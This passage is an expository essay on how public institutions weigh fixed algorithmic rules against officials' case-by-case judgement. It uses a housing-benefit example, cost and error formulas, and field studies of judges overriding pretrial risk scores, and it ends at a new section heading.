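# Algorithmic rules and human judgement in institutional decisions assisted by AI

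## What is an institution choosing between when it adopts an algorithm?

Courts, tax offices, benefit agencies and licensing authorities decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as who gets a grant, who pays a fine and who waits for trial in jail. They apply rules fixed in advance and rely on officials to weigh what the rules leave out. Since the 1960s they have also used computers, at first to store files and print letters, later to calculate entitlements and score people for risk, and most recently to read free text and answer questions about it. When a program's output settles a case or shapes how an official settles it, the practice is usually called algorithmic decision-making. An institution that adopts such a program chooses how much of the answer to fix in advance and who or what decides the rest.

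Suppose a town's housing-benefit regulations grant a rent allowance to any household with an income below €2,000 a month, and allow the office to pay a household above the limit if a refusal would cause "undue hardship". The income limit is a rule, a directive that fixes in advance which facts matter and what follows from them. The hardship clause is a standard, which sets an aim and leaves the officer to decide how it applies in each case. An officer who handles a hardship request has discretion, meaning the authority to choose between outcomes within the limits of the law. She uses judgement when she decides by weighing the particular facts, including facts that no rule listed. If she and two colleagues exchange reasons before deciding a difficult case, each open to changing her mind, they deliberate. An officer can exercise discretion without using judgement, for example by refusing every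 hardship request that arrives on a Friday.

### Why the income limit misfires, and why better drafting cannot cure it

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation. A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on a generalisation about age and responsible driving that is known to be wrong about some people. The income limit rests on the generalisation that households below €2,000 a month cannot afford their rent. A retired couple with €1,400 a month and €300,000 in savings qualifies but can afford the rent, so the rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases that its purpose does not. The rule is also under-inclusive, because a mother with €2,060 a month who spends €500 of it on night care for a disabled son cannot afford her rent but does not qualify.

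The officer's decision on the mother's file shows whether the office has a rule at all. If the officer pays because the limit exists to help people in exactly this position, she has treated it as a rule of thumb, which binds only where it gives the right answer anyway. If she refuses because €2,060 is more than €2,000, the limit is entrenched and works as a rule. Schauer places between the two a decision-maker who looks for the best result in each case but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. He treats all of this as a continuum. A police officer told to ticket everyone above 55 miles an hour only has to measure speed, while one told to "ensure safe driving" must also work out what safe driving is.

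The hardship clause lets the office correct the limit by adding the mother, but not by removing the couple. This reflects a choice about which mistake is worse. Schauer observes that, under a "no dogs" rule, letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a smaller assertion of official power than stretching the rule to keep out bears and pigs, but he adds that this impression depends on a view about which official errors do more harm. The clause's drafters did not trust officers to narrow the rule, which in a benefit office means taking money from people who meet its terms.

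The town could write a better limit, but no wording would settle every case in advance. The Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained why in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates share only some of its features, and the word "vehicle" does not settle whether the rule covers them. Hart called this the open texture of rules. The word "income" is also open-textured. Wages are plainly income, but a loan from a brother or money raised through an online appeal to pay for surgery may not be. Definitions reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, because they consist of general words that also need interpreting.

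Language is only part of the problem, Hart argued, because people who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not fully settled what they want. Until a child arrives at the park with an electric toy car, nobody has decided whether quiet matters more than the child's pleasure. The town council that wrote "income" had no view on online appeals. Someone has to choose when the case comes up, and a drafter who fixes the word's meaning beforehand makes that choice, in Hart's phrase, "in advance, but also in the dark".

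Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, thought that even cases that seem plain can't be decided without asking what the rule is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, retells his counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could say whether a ban on vehicles covered it without considering the ban's purpose. The housing office faces a similar problem whenever an employer pays six months of back wages in one month. The money is clearly income, and it puts a poor household over the limit.

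### How discretion came to the counter and then moved to the software

For most of the twentieth century, the official at the counter decided cases like the loan, the back pay and the night care. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, gave that name to agencies such as schools, police forces, lower courts and welfare departments, whose staff meet the public and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. He argued that their decisions, added together, are the policy that citizens actually get. He included clerks in welfare and public housing agencies, even though rules and fairly close supervision constrained them. More rules did not reliably reduce discretion, because welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could enforce them only selectively.

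Lipsky gives three reasons why discretion persists. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme. Many also call for a response to the human side of the case, because the public wants compassion as well as impartiality. Finally, discretion sustains workers' self-respect and clients' belief that workers can help them, which gives the welfare state some of its legitimacy.

Officials also defend their discretion through the way they classify facts. American veterans' hospitals were not allowed to treat outpatients, except for people who needed tests before an expected admission. Lipsky reports that few people on the pre-admission list were ever admitted. When the hospitals introduced an outpatient programme, one hospital enrolled 148 patients in five months, 51 of them straight from the pre-admission list. Over the same period, the list fell from 122 to 73. Lipsky infers that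 doctors had been using the list to treat people as they thought best. The figures come from a single hospital, but they fit his inference well.

Computers changed who holds this power. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change at the Dutch student grants office. In the office's street-level period, officials knew many of the students, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave girls less than boys on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, and each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail. Staff typed in forms, the computer made and printed the decision, and an official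 assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call an office that works this way a screen-level bureaucracy. From the late 1990s, applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the office began to turn into a system-level bureaucracy. In such a bureaucracy, officials do not normally handle individual cases, and the key staff are the people who design and link the systems.

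The designers also have discretion. They decide how to define a vague term and which databases to connect, and each decision applies to everyone. In the student grants system, they translated the law on travel expenses in a way that the administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis see an advantage in automation, since a program does not look out of the window to see who came by car, as an official might, but they worry about rigidity. Under the automated Dutch system for traffic fines, a driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing no longer got the reduction that a prosecutor could once have granted. Their remedies include hardship clauses, which reintroduce a standard and an official to apply it.

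Later research qualifies this account but does not overturn it. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. It also cites work by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that officials in such agencies kept some freedom of interpretation, which the technology had only hidden. Where a program decides from what staff enter, staff can still choose what to enter, as the veterans' doctors did.

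### Three kinds of algorithm

A coded rule is a legal rule that programmers have turned into if/then steps, such as "if income is below €2,000, pay." Bovens and Zouridis point out that law with this structure is easy to put into software, while law that only lists the interests an official must weigh is not. Norway fully automated its housing aid in this way. Zouridis and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jon Bing, who remarked that nobody would want to call such a conventional system artificial intelligence.

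A statistical score takes its generalisation from past cases instead of from a legislator. In the simplest form the program computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a recorded fact about the household, such as its rent or number of children, and each w is a weight that analysts have fitted to old files. Suppose that the housing office wants to automate its hardship clause. It could look up which households above the limit fell behind with the rent within six months, fit the weights that best predict this, and pay every new applicant whose score exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off makes the score behave like a rule. Equal inputs give equal results, and wherever the office sets the line, some households fall on the wrong side of it. There is a further gap between the thing predicted and the thing the law cares about: a family that pays its rent by skipping meals never falls into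 arrears, and the score would treat it as safe.

Scores of this kind are common where the stakes are high. Judges use risk scores before trial and at sentencing, and child-protection workers use them to choose which families to investigate (Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, spent eight months at an American child-welfare agency and found four algorithms in daily use, on matters including the stability of foster placements and the risk of sex trafficking. They note that public agencies often poorly and inconsistently define the outcomes they want to predict, which is the same problem as in the arrears example, but in a more serious setting.

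Coded rules and scores with a cut-off are both algorithmic rules, since a computer applies them in the same way to every case. A language model, by contrast, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply, and it can be given a written criterion to apply. The office can give it the hardship clause, some guidance and the mother's letter, and ask whether a refusal would cause undue hardship and why. Nobody has to list the relevant facts beforehand, so the night care can affect the answer even if no form has a box for it. Researchers have begun to test, in experiments with AI judges, whether a model weighs such facts as a person would. The drawback is that nobody can work out the result from the instructions in advance. Old coded rules can also become hard to trace. Zouridis and colleagues found that in the Dutch tax and child-benefit systems, even IT experts could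 not isolate the decision rules from the surrounding process.

### Who settles the case

Any of these programs can sit at different distances from the decision. In order of how much the program does, the housing office could choose between five arrangements:

1. A person decides alone. The officer reads the file and makes up her mind.
2. AI supplies information. A program fetches wage data or summarises a long letter, and proposes no outcome. It still has some influence, since the officer may never learn what the summary left out.
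3. AI recommends. The program proposes "pay" or "refuse", and the officer accepts the proposal or overrides it.
4. AI decides, with review on request. The letter goes out automatically, and an officer opens the file only if the household objects.
5. AI decides alone, and the office offers no human review.

AI supports a decision when people still form it and answer for it, and replaces them when its output settles the matter in practice. An organisation chart does not show which is happening. In the early 1980s, officials at the Dutch student grants office were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice the officials "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer had decided. Green examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that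 most research finds people unable to provide the oversight these policies expect.

The arrangements in the middle of the list can be risky too. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them, and that most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. One agency can also use several arrangements at once. At the Dutch tax administration, human officials judge some returns, but fraud-risk rules in the software select which ones.

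Moving down the list does not necessarily mean moving from judgement to rules, because officials can follow rules of their own and algorithms can apply standards. Lipsky describes how officials with too many files learn to recognise types of case and process each type in the same way. Saxena and colleagues count such mental shortcuts as one of the three components of discretion, alongside professional expertise and value judgements. The smaller grant for girls, for example, was an unwritten rule. A formula can often capture these habits, as researchers found with the decisions of magistrates. If a coded rule replaced the official who turned away students with cars, the office would lose very little judgement. An office can also give a language model the words "undue hardship" as they stand, with no list of qualifying facts. The office then still has a standard, but the model applies it instead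 of an official.

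## When does a fixed rule decide better than case-by-case judgement?

A language model could make the hardship clause much cheaper to apply. Cost is one of the main reasons for having an income limit, so a cheaper hardship clause would be a reason to reconsider the choice between the two. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, set out the economic comparison that later writers still use. A rule usually costs more to create than a standard, because someone has to work out the answers before any case arrives. A standard usually costs more to use, because officials have to work out what it requires in each case, as do citizens who want to know beforehand how it applies to them.

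### What a rule and a standard cost

A simplified version of the comparison looks like this:

total cost = F + n × (a + e)

F is the fixed cost of writing the directive, n is the number of cases, a is the cost of applying the directive to one case, and e is the average cost of its errors per case.

The figures in this example are invented and in euros. The income limit costs 500,000 to write, because the town has to survey rents and incomes before it can pick a number. Checking a payslip to apply it costs 5 a case. Its errors cost an average of 60 a case, through payments to couples with savings and refusals to families with high care bills. The hardship clause costs only 50,000 to write, but an officer has to read the whole file, which costs 80 a case, and her errors cost an average of 30. Each case therefore costs 65 under the rule and 110 under the standard. The rule costs 450,000 more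 to write but saves 45 a case, so the two break even at 10,000 cases.

Suppose that a language model cuts the cost of applying the standard from 80 to 20 a case. Each case then costs 50 in total, which is 15 less than under the rule. The standard is also cheaper to write, so it would be cheaper at every volume if the office did not have to build the system and test it on files that officers have already decided. If this work raises the standard's fixed cost to 800,000, which is 300,000 more than the rule's, the standard is cheaper only above 20,000 cases.

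| Number of cases | Officers apply the standard | Income limit | AI applies the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 600,000 | 825,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 15,000 | 1,700,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,550,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,450,000 | 3,100,000 | 2,800,000 |

On these figures, a small town should leave the decisions to its officers, a medium-sized one should use the income limit, and only a large one should pay for the model. The case for the model in a large town depends on its errors costing no more than an officer's. If they cost 45 a case instead of 30, each case costs the same as under the rule, and no number of cases will recover the extra 300,000. A supplier can quote the office a price for running the model, but the office can learn the cost of the model's errors only by testing it.

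The comparison also depends on which rule the office considers. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from whether its content is set before or after people act. People tend to treat these as one question, but rules and standards can each be detailed or crude. The town could keep its limit and add a deduction for care costs and a ceiling on savings. Suppose this finer rule costs 700,000 to write, plus 48 a case, of which 8 is for applying it and 40 is for errors. It would then be cheaper than the AI-applied standard at every volume. An office that compares a new model only with its old, crude limit could easily miss this cheaper option.

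### How much a person has to know to beat the rule

The error costs of 60 and 30 are based on the assumption that officers decide better than the rule does. Officers do know more, since they can read about the night care. But they also make mistakes that a rule doesn't, and these can outweigh the benefit of knowing more.

Suppose that the office has to set the amount of each allowance, and that the rule gives the right amount on average. In any one case the right amount differs from the rule's figure because of facts that the rule ignores. Call the variance of these differences V. An officer sees and uses some of the ignored facts, and q is the share of V that she accounts for in this way. She may also be too generous or too strict on average, which is bias. And she may give different amounts to like households depending on her mood or on which file she read before, which is noise. If these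 parts are independent of one another, then

rule's expected squared error = V

officer's expected squared error = (1 − q)V + bias² + noise

The idea that noise is a separate part of error, as damaging as bias, comes from *Noise* (2021) by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They measure noise as a standard deviation and square it, while here it is already a variance. Squaring the errors makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones, which seems right for rent.

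Suppose V is 100, q is 0.6 and bias is 4, with amounts measured in tens of euros. The rule then typically misses by €100, and the officer is €40 too generous on average. If her noise is 30, her expected squared error is 40 + 16 + 30 = 86, so she is more accurate than the rule, whose expected squared error is 100. If she knows the same facts but her noise is 50, her error is 106 and the rule is more accurate. In general, the officer is more accurate only when bias² + noise is less than qV, which here means noise below 44.

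The office can gain some of this accuracy by having two officers assess each file separately and averaging their figures. Independent noise then falls from 50 to 25, and the total error falls to 81. The shared bias remains, and the office pays for two readings of every file.

Harris County in Texas, which includes Houston, has set bail both by a rigid rule and case by case. Before a court settlement in 2019, a fixed schedule tied release in minor criminal cases to the ability to pay, and the county jailed many poor defendants as a result. In the formula's terms, the schedule had no noise and a very large V. The settlement gave magistrates more discretion, particularly over a smaller group of more serious misdemeanours. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 21 of these magistrates used that discretion in 22,361 cases. After a hearing, the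 magistrates either released the defendant on a personal bond or set cash bail.

Among cases that looked alike in the court data, the same magistrate gave the same ruling 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. Some of this disagreement may come from facts missing from the data, so there is probably less noise than the 55% rate implies. But missing facts should lower the 76% rate too, so the gap of about 21 points is harder to explain without noise.

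Manchanda and colleagues also tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a short series of yes/no questions about matters such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations. Trees of up to five levels matched between 75% and 100% of a magistrate's decisions, after the researchers set aside the decisions that no good tree could explain. These match rates are less impressive because the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so always predicting refusal would match more than four decisions in five across the county.

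The researchers set aside between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions. They read the hearing records for a sample of these and could explain every one. Some involved errors in the forms, some involved charges in other counties that the data left out, and in the rest the magistrate had mentioned a detail of the case that nobody had recorded. The term q measures facts like these. The study does not compare the rulings with what defendants later did, so it can't show whether the extra facts made the rulings better. How well officials use such facts when they depart from an algorithm's advice is a separate question. The form errors also count against the rule, because a computer that applies a rule to a wrong record can get the wrong answer. The formula above ignores this problem because it assumes that the rule's inputs are correct.

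Replacing each magistrate with the decision tree that imitates her would not make the county's rulings consistent, because the county would then have 21 different trees. It would have to choose one for everybody, and it could not tell from past rulings alone which one is best.

Bernstein (2025) defends rules on similar grounds in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, arguing that the flexible standards the US Supreme Court writes often produce inconsistent and unworkable results when lower courts apply them. But some variation may be acceptable. The formula assumes that every case has one right answer, while Daily Journal's *The Art of Judging in the Era of AI* points out that judges often face questions on which the law allows more than one. The article warns that AI threatens this kind of choice even when it makes no mistake, a risk it calls "discretion flattening". This is a fair objection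 to counting every difference between two judges as an error. It is less persuasive for the mother with the night-care bill, who would reasonably object if her rent depended on which officer was working that day, even if both answers were defensible.

### What the formulas leave out

Neither formula accounts for people changing what they do once they know the rule. A woman who earns €2,060 can qualify by asking her employer to hold back €70 until next month. If enough people do this, the limit no longer separates the households it was meant to separate. The office could hide the limit or replace it with a score whose weights it keeps secret, but honest applicants could not then work out whether they qualify.

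For speed limits and safety laws, by contrast, lawmakers want people to respond to the rule. Kaplow argues that where people can learn more easily what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only after they act. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* gives the example of Montana, which once replaced its numerical speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. The change led to much litigation, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it did not give drivers enough notice of what it required.

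Vague standards have one advantage for a state that lacks the capacity to enforce its laws. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, show that when a state fails to enforce a rule, people learn fairly clearly that it lacks that capacity, and some then break the rule with impunity. Under a standard, they are less sure why nobody was punished, and the doubt may keep them compliant. The argument fits a factory deciding how much to spend on pollution control better than a benefit claimant, who mostly wants to know what she is owed.

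The formulas also measure error one case at a time, so they do not show the total effect of a single error that affects every case. Suppose a programmer's mistake makes every allowance €40 too low. This adds only 16 to the rule's expected squared error, taking it from 100 to 116, but across 10,000 households the town underpays by €400,000 a month. An officer's noise of 50 means a larger typical error of about €71 in each case, but these errors go in both directions, so they would typically change the monthly total by only about €7,000. The Dutch student grants office made a repeating error when its designers mistranslated the law on travel expenses. But an office that finds such an error can correct the code once and recalculate every payment, which is not possible with 10,000 separate misjudgements.

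Finally, the rule becomes biased if rents rise and the town leaves its amounts unchanged. Once the amounts are €50 too low on average, the rule's expected squared error is 100 + 25 = 125, and even the noisy officer, at 106, is more accurate, provided she has noticed the change in rents. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) objects to the common wish to protect law against change and argues that the future needs protection from the law instead. That is strongly worded, but an outdated income limit does harm people, and how much depends on whether the town has a working procedure for revising it.

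### Would cheap prediction end the choice?

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that computers will eliminate the basic cost trade-off between rules and standards by making possible a new form of law, the micro-directive. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, one for every possible situation. When a person faced a legal choice, the machine would send her the command that fits. A driver might see "52 miles an hour" on the dashboard because it is raining and the school has just closed. The mother might get a message in March telling her that she qualifies for €310. Each command would be as clear as a rule and as closely fitted to the case as a good decision under a standard.

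Casey and Niblett have applied the same idea to private agreements. In what they call a self-driving contract, the parties agree only on broad objectives, and software fills in the specific terms when performance is due, using information that nobody had when the contract was signed.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue in *Power and Prediction* (2022) that organisations follow rules, doing the same thing every time, when they can't predict what will happen in each case. When AI makes prediction easy, they argue, an organisation can decide case by case instead. The housing office uses an income limit partly because it can't tell which households will be unable to pay their rent. If it could, it would need the limit much less.

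Writers disagree about whether AI will move law towards rules or standards. Law & Liberty expects computation to favour standards, because a driver's app could use earlier court decisions to predict what a judge would call reasonable on a given road in given weather. Such an app would have given Montana's drivers notice of what the law required. Fagan and Levmore (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion*, report the opposite expectation, that AI will move law towards rules because lawmakers can use large amounts of data to write finely tuned ones. Both could be right under the cost formula, since software that predicts how officials will apply a standard makes the standard cheaper to use, and software that finds better dividing lines makes a detailed rule cheaper to write. Which form gains will depend on which cost falls further, and there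 is no reason to expect the same result in traffic law and housing benefit.

The trade-off remains in both cases. Whoever builds and tests a catalogue with a command for every situation pays a large fixed cost before the first command goes out. In the worked example, the increase in fixed cost from 50,000 to 800,000 ruled out the model for towns with fewer than 20,000 cases.

Someone also has to choose the goal. Casey and Niblett compare their contract to a self-driving car, which picks the lane and the speed but leaves the passenger to say where she is going. In housing benefit the destination is the difficult part. Suppose that a model can state the probability p that a household will suffer hardship without the allowance. The office still has to decide how high p must be before it pays. If refusing a household in need is exactly as bad as paying one that could have managed, it should pay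 whenever p is above one half. If the wrongful refusal is four times as bad, it should pay whenever p is above one fifth, because

p × 4 > (1 − p) × 1 when p > 1/5

For a household with p = 0.3, these two views lead to opposite decisions, and improving the model will not settle which view is right. The town council could choose the ratio openly, which would be better than setting an income limit that makes the same choice without stating it. But the council would also have to define hardship and decide how to weigh a skipped meal against an unpaid bill. Nobody will settle some of these questions until a case raises them, as with Hart's electric toy car.

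Choosing AI may even change an institution's goals. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* argues that AI in the courts will both encourage and benefit from a shift towards "codified justice", which favours standard treatment over discretionary moral judgement. If so, an institution can't simply decide on its values and then choose an AI system to suit them.

The catalogue also has difficulty with cases its builders did not foresee. Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, treats brittleness as an unsolved problem for micro-directives. Fagan and Levmore trace it to machine learning's reliance on regularities in past data. Machine learning loses its advantage when the future differs from the past, as happens whenever new variables appear. They argue that rules will prevail where measurement is straightforward and prediction is accurate,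 but that the law should use standards and trust AI less where measurement is difficult.

They name several obstacles to measurement. One is overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its data as if they were patterns. An office that fits weights for 50 facts to 200 old hardship files will probably find that some irrelevant detail, such as the month of application, seems to matter. Another is the omitted variable, which can turn a relationship upside down. Suppose that the town sends debt advisers to some households and records who later falls behind with the rent:

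| Household's work | Fell behind, with advice | Fell behind, without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Insecure | 270 of 900 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All households | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

Households that receive advice fall into arrears less often than those that don't, whether their work is secure or insecure. In the combined figures, however, advised households fall into arrears more than twice as often, because the advisers mostly visited households with insecure work. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. If the files do not record job security, a model will associate a visit from an adviser with a higher risk of arrears. That forecast is correct only while the advisers keep choosing the same sort of household. If the town offers advice to everyone and half of each group accepts, 17.5% of advised households will fall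 behind, against 25% of the others. The unchanged model will then wrongly predict a higher risk for advised households. An officer who knows about the new policy could see the problem as soon as the policy starts.

Fagan and Levmore apply this reasoning to bail, sentencing, company law and contract law, and conclude that people working with AI can do better than AI alone. They also suggest that we should not expect AI to outperform people in law, because huge sets of legal data are rare. That argument, made in 2019, applies to models that learn from case files. A language model can answer a hardship request without any old files from the town, but the office still needs cases with known outcomes to check how good its answers are, and it will have none for a new kind of hardship.

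## How well do officials judge when they depart from an algorithm's advice?

An officer who learns of a new policy before the model's builders do is in a position that the American psychologist Paul Meehl described in the 1950s. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. A colleague who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. In a broken-leg case, a person knows a decisive fact that the algorithm does not use. Officials who override an algorithm (depart from its recommendation) often believe they have found such a case.

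Meehl did not think that people often found exceptions that justified overriding a formula. His book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas, and in almost all of them the formulas did as well or better. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite a later review of fifty-six years of such comparisons and accept that statistical models generally predict better than experts. The same seems to hold for bail. Manchanda and colleagues cite an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

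These comparisons set a formula alone against a person alone. An official who sees the formula's answer and may depart from it could do better than either, but only if she is careful. Suppose the housing office's score gives wrong advice in 40 of 1,000 hardship files, each time because of a fact it does not use. An officer spots 30 of these, but she also mistakenly sees an exception in 48, or 5%, of the 960 files where the advice was right. Her overrides correct 30 errors and create 48, so the office ends up with 58 errors instead of 40. She found three quarters of the real exceptions but still made the decisions worse overall, because real exceptions are rare and there were many more files in which she could see a false one.

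### The outcomes nobody sees

Researchers have trouble counting good and bad overrides because they can't observe many of the outcomes. If a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. An employer never sees the work of the applicants it rejected, and an agency that moves a child into foster care can't observe what would have happened at home. The housing office, by contrast, can see whether the households it refused fell into arrears, but not whether the households it paid would have done so without the money.

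Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision selects which cases have an observable outcome. As a result, some overrides can't be checked individually. If a judge jails a defendant against the algorithm's advice, no later event can prove her wrong about that defendant, whereas a release that goes badly may be reported in the news. Each of the field studies below has to work around this problem, and its conclusions are only as reliable as the method it uses.

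### Ninety per cent of the judges in one city did worse

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic American city that adopted a pretrial risk score earlier than most of the country. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. If judges had other legitimate aims, they could look inaccurate while doing their jobs properly. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode the algorithm for 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of those it recommended detaining.

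Angelova and her co-authors compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge doesn't look unskilled merely because she accepts more risk. If a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, they compare those 800 with the 800 who have the lowest risk scores. But the judge will have jailed some of the low-scoring defendants, and how they would have behaved if released is unknown. The researchers can estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants.

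In a simplified example with invented numbers, judges who release 80% of low-scored defendants see misconduct in 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 11%. Extending a line through these two points to a release rate of 100% suggests that about 12% of all low-scored defendants would misbehave if released. This extrapolation is the weakest part of the method, but the researchers got similar results when they drew the line in other ways or calculated bounds for the detained defendants. The results were also similar when they counted only missed court dates or only new violent crimes.

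The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it in both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges did not differ much from the others in demographics, political affiliation or years of experience, and they ranged from strict to lenient. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar in the court data. The difference seems to come from how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. The researchers built a second model for each group to predict the judges' own release decisions from the recorded data. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions,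 so the part of their judgement that it could not reproduce reflected useful knowledge. The weaker judges did worse than their model because that part of their judgement was mostly noise.

Some of this noise came from judges' reactions to earlier cases. After a weaker judge heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, she became less likely to release other, unrelated defendants. In the chart NBER reproduces, the weaker judges' release rate falls by roughly 12 percentage points within two work periods, while the better judges' rate hardly changes. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to recorded aggravating factors, which were more predictive.

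In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to demographic factors, including race. The better judges also attached conditions such as drug treatment more often and relied less on money bail. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Judges may not decide the way they say they do, and part of the better judges' advantage may come from choosing conditions that keep defendants out of trouble rather than from predicting who will get into it.

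The few comparable studies outside the courts are mostly consistent with this result. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse hires. They also cite research on patients with an irregular heartbeat, where many doctors' departures from the treatment guidelines were no better than random. However, another study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

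### A judge who did better than the score

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a more favourable picture of a judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first-arrest cases in which the judge could either release the defendant on a signature, with no deposit, or set cash bail. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, and the same judge decided the rest without it.

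Randomisation gets around the missing outcomes in an elegant way. Suppose that two random groups each contain 1,000 defendants. Because the groups are alike, they should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases 640 such people with the score and 620 without it, then she must have set unnecessary cash bail for 20 fewer people with the score. Nobody has to know how many unnecessary bail orders there were in total. In symbols, if R is the share of defendants whom the judge releases and who behave well, and U is the share who would have behaved well but got cash bail, then

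U(with score) − U(without score) = R(without score) − R(with score)

because R + U is the same in both groups. The other kind of mistake, a release followed by misconduct, is visible already.

The judge disagreed with the score's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it, but error rates did not change significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the score recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended release. They found no sign in either group that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at knowing when to depart from it.

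The trial had no group in which bail was based on the score alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results that approach could have had. This works fairly well because, in most disagreements, the score's recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision. In the group without the score, the judge released 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, so their conduct after release is on record. The judge set cash bail for only 89 people for whom the score recommended release. Even allowing for uncertainty about how such people would have behaved if released, following the score alone would have produced substantially more unnecessary cash bail. Its overall error rate for new violent crime would also have been significantly higher than the judge's.

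This result conflicts less with the findings of Angelova and colleagues than it seems. They hold the release rate fixed, so they test whether a judge can rank defendants by risk better than the algorithm does. The Wisconsin comparison uses the county's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. In the group without the score, the county recommended cash bail in 36.5% of cases, while the judge set it in 25.2%. A score that ranks people well can still lead to poor advice if officials set the cut-off in the wrong place. The judge may have been better at ranking, at choosing the cut-off, or at both, and the comparison can't separate these.

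The result also depends on how much weight each kind of mistake is given. When the outcome is a missed court date, the judge is clearly preferable only if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.63 times as much as a wrong release. For new violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. The researchers tried every ratio from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score was clearly preferable.

They also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and it too set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it had no information from the hearing, so this is a weak test of what a language model could do with a full file. The trial's data are interim and cover about 40% of the enrolled cases, and a study of one judge can't show how common such judges are. If Dane County resembles the city that Angelova and her co-authors studied, this judge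 might be one of the better 10%.

### Call workers and a faulty score

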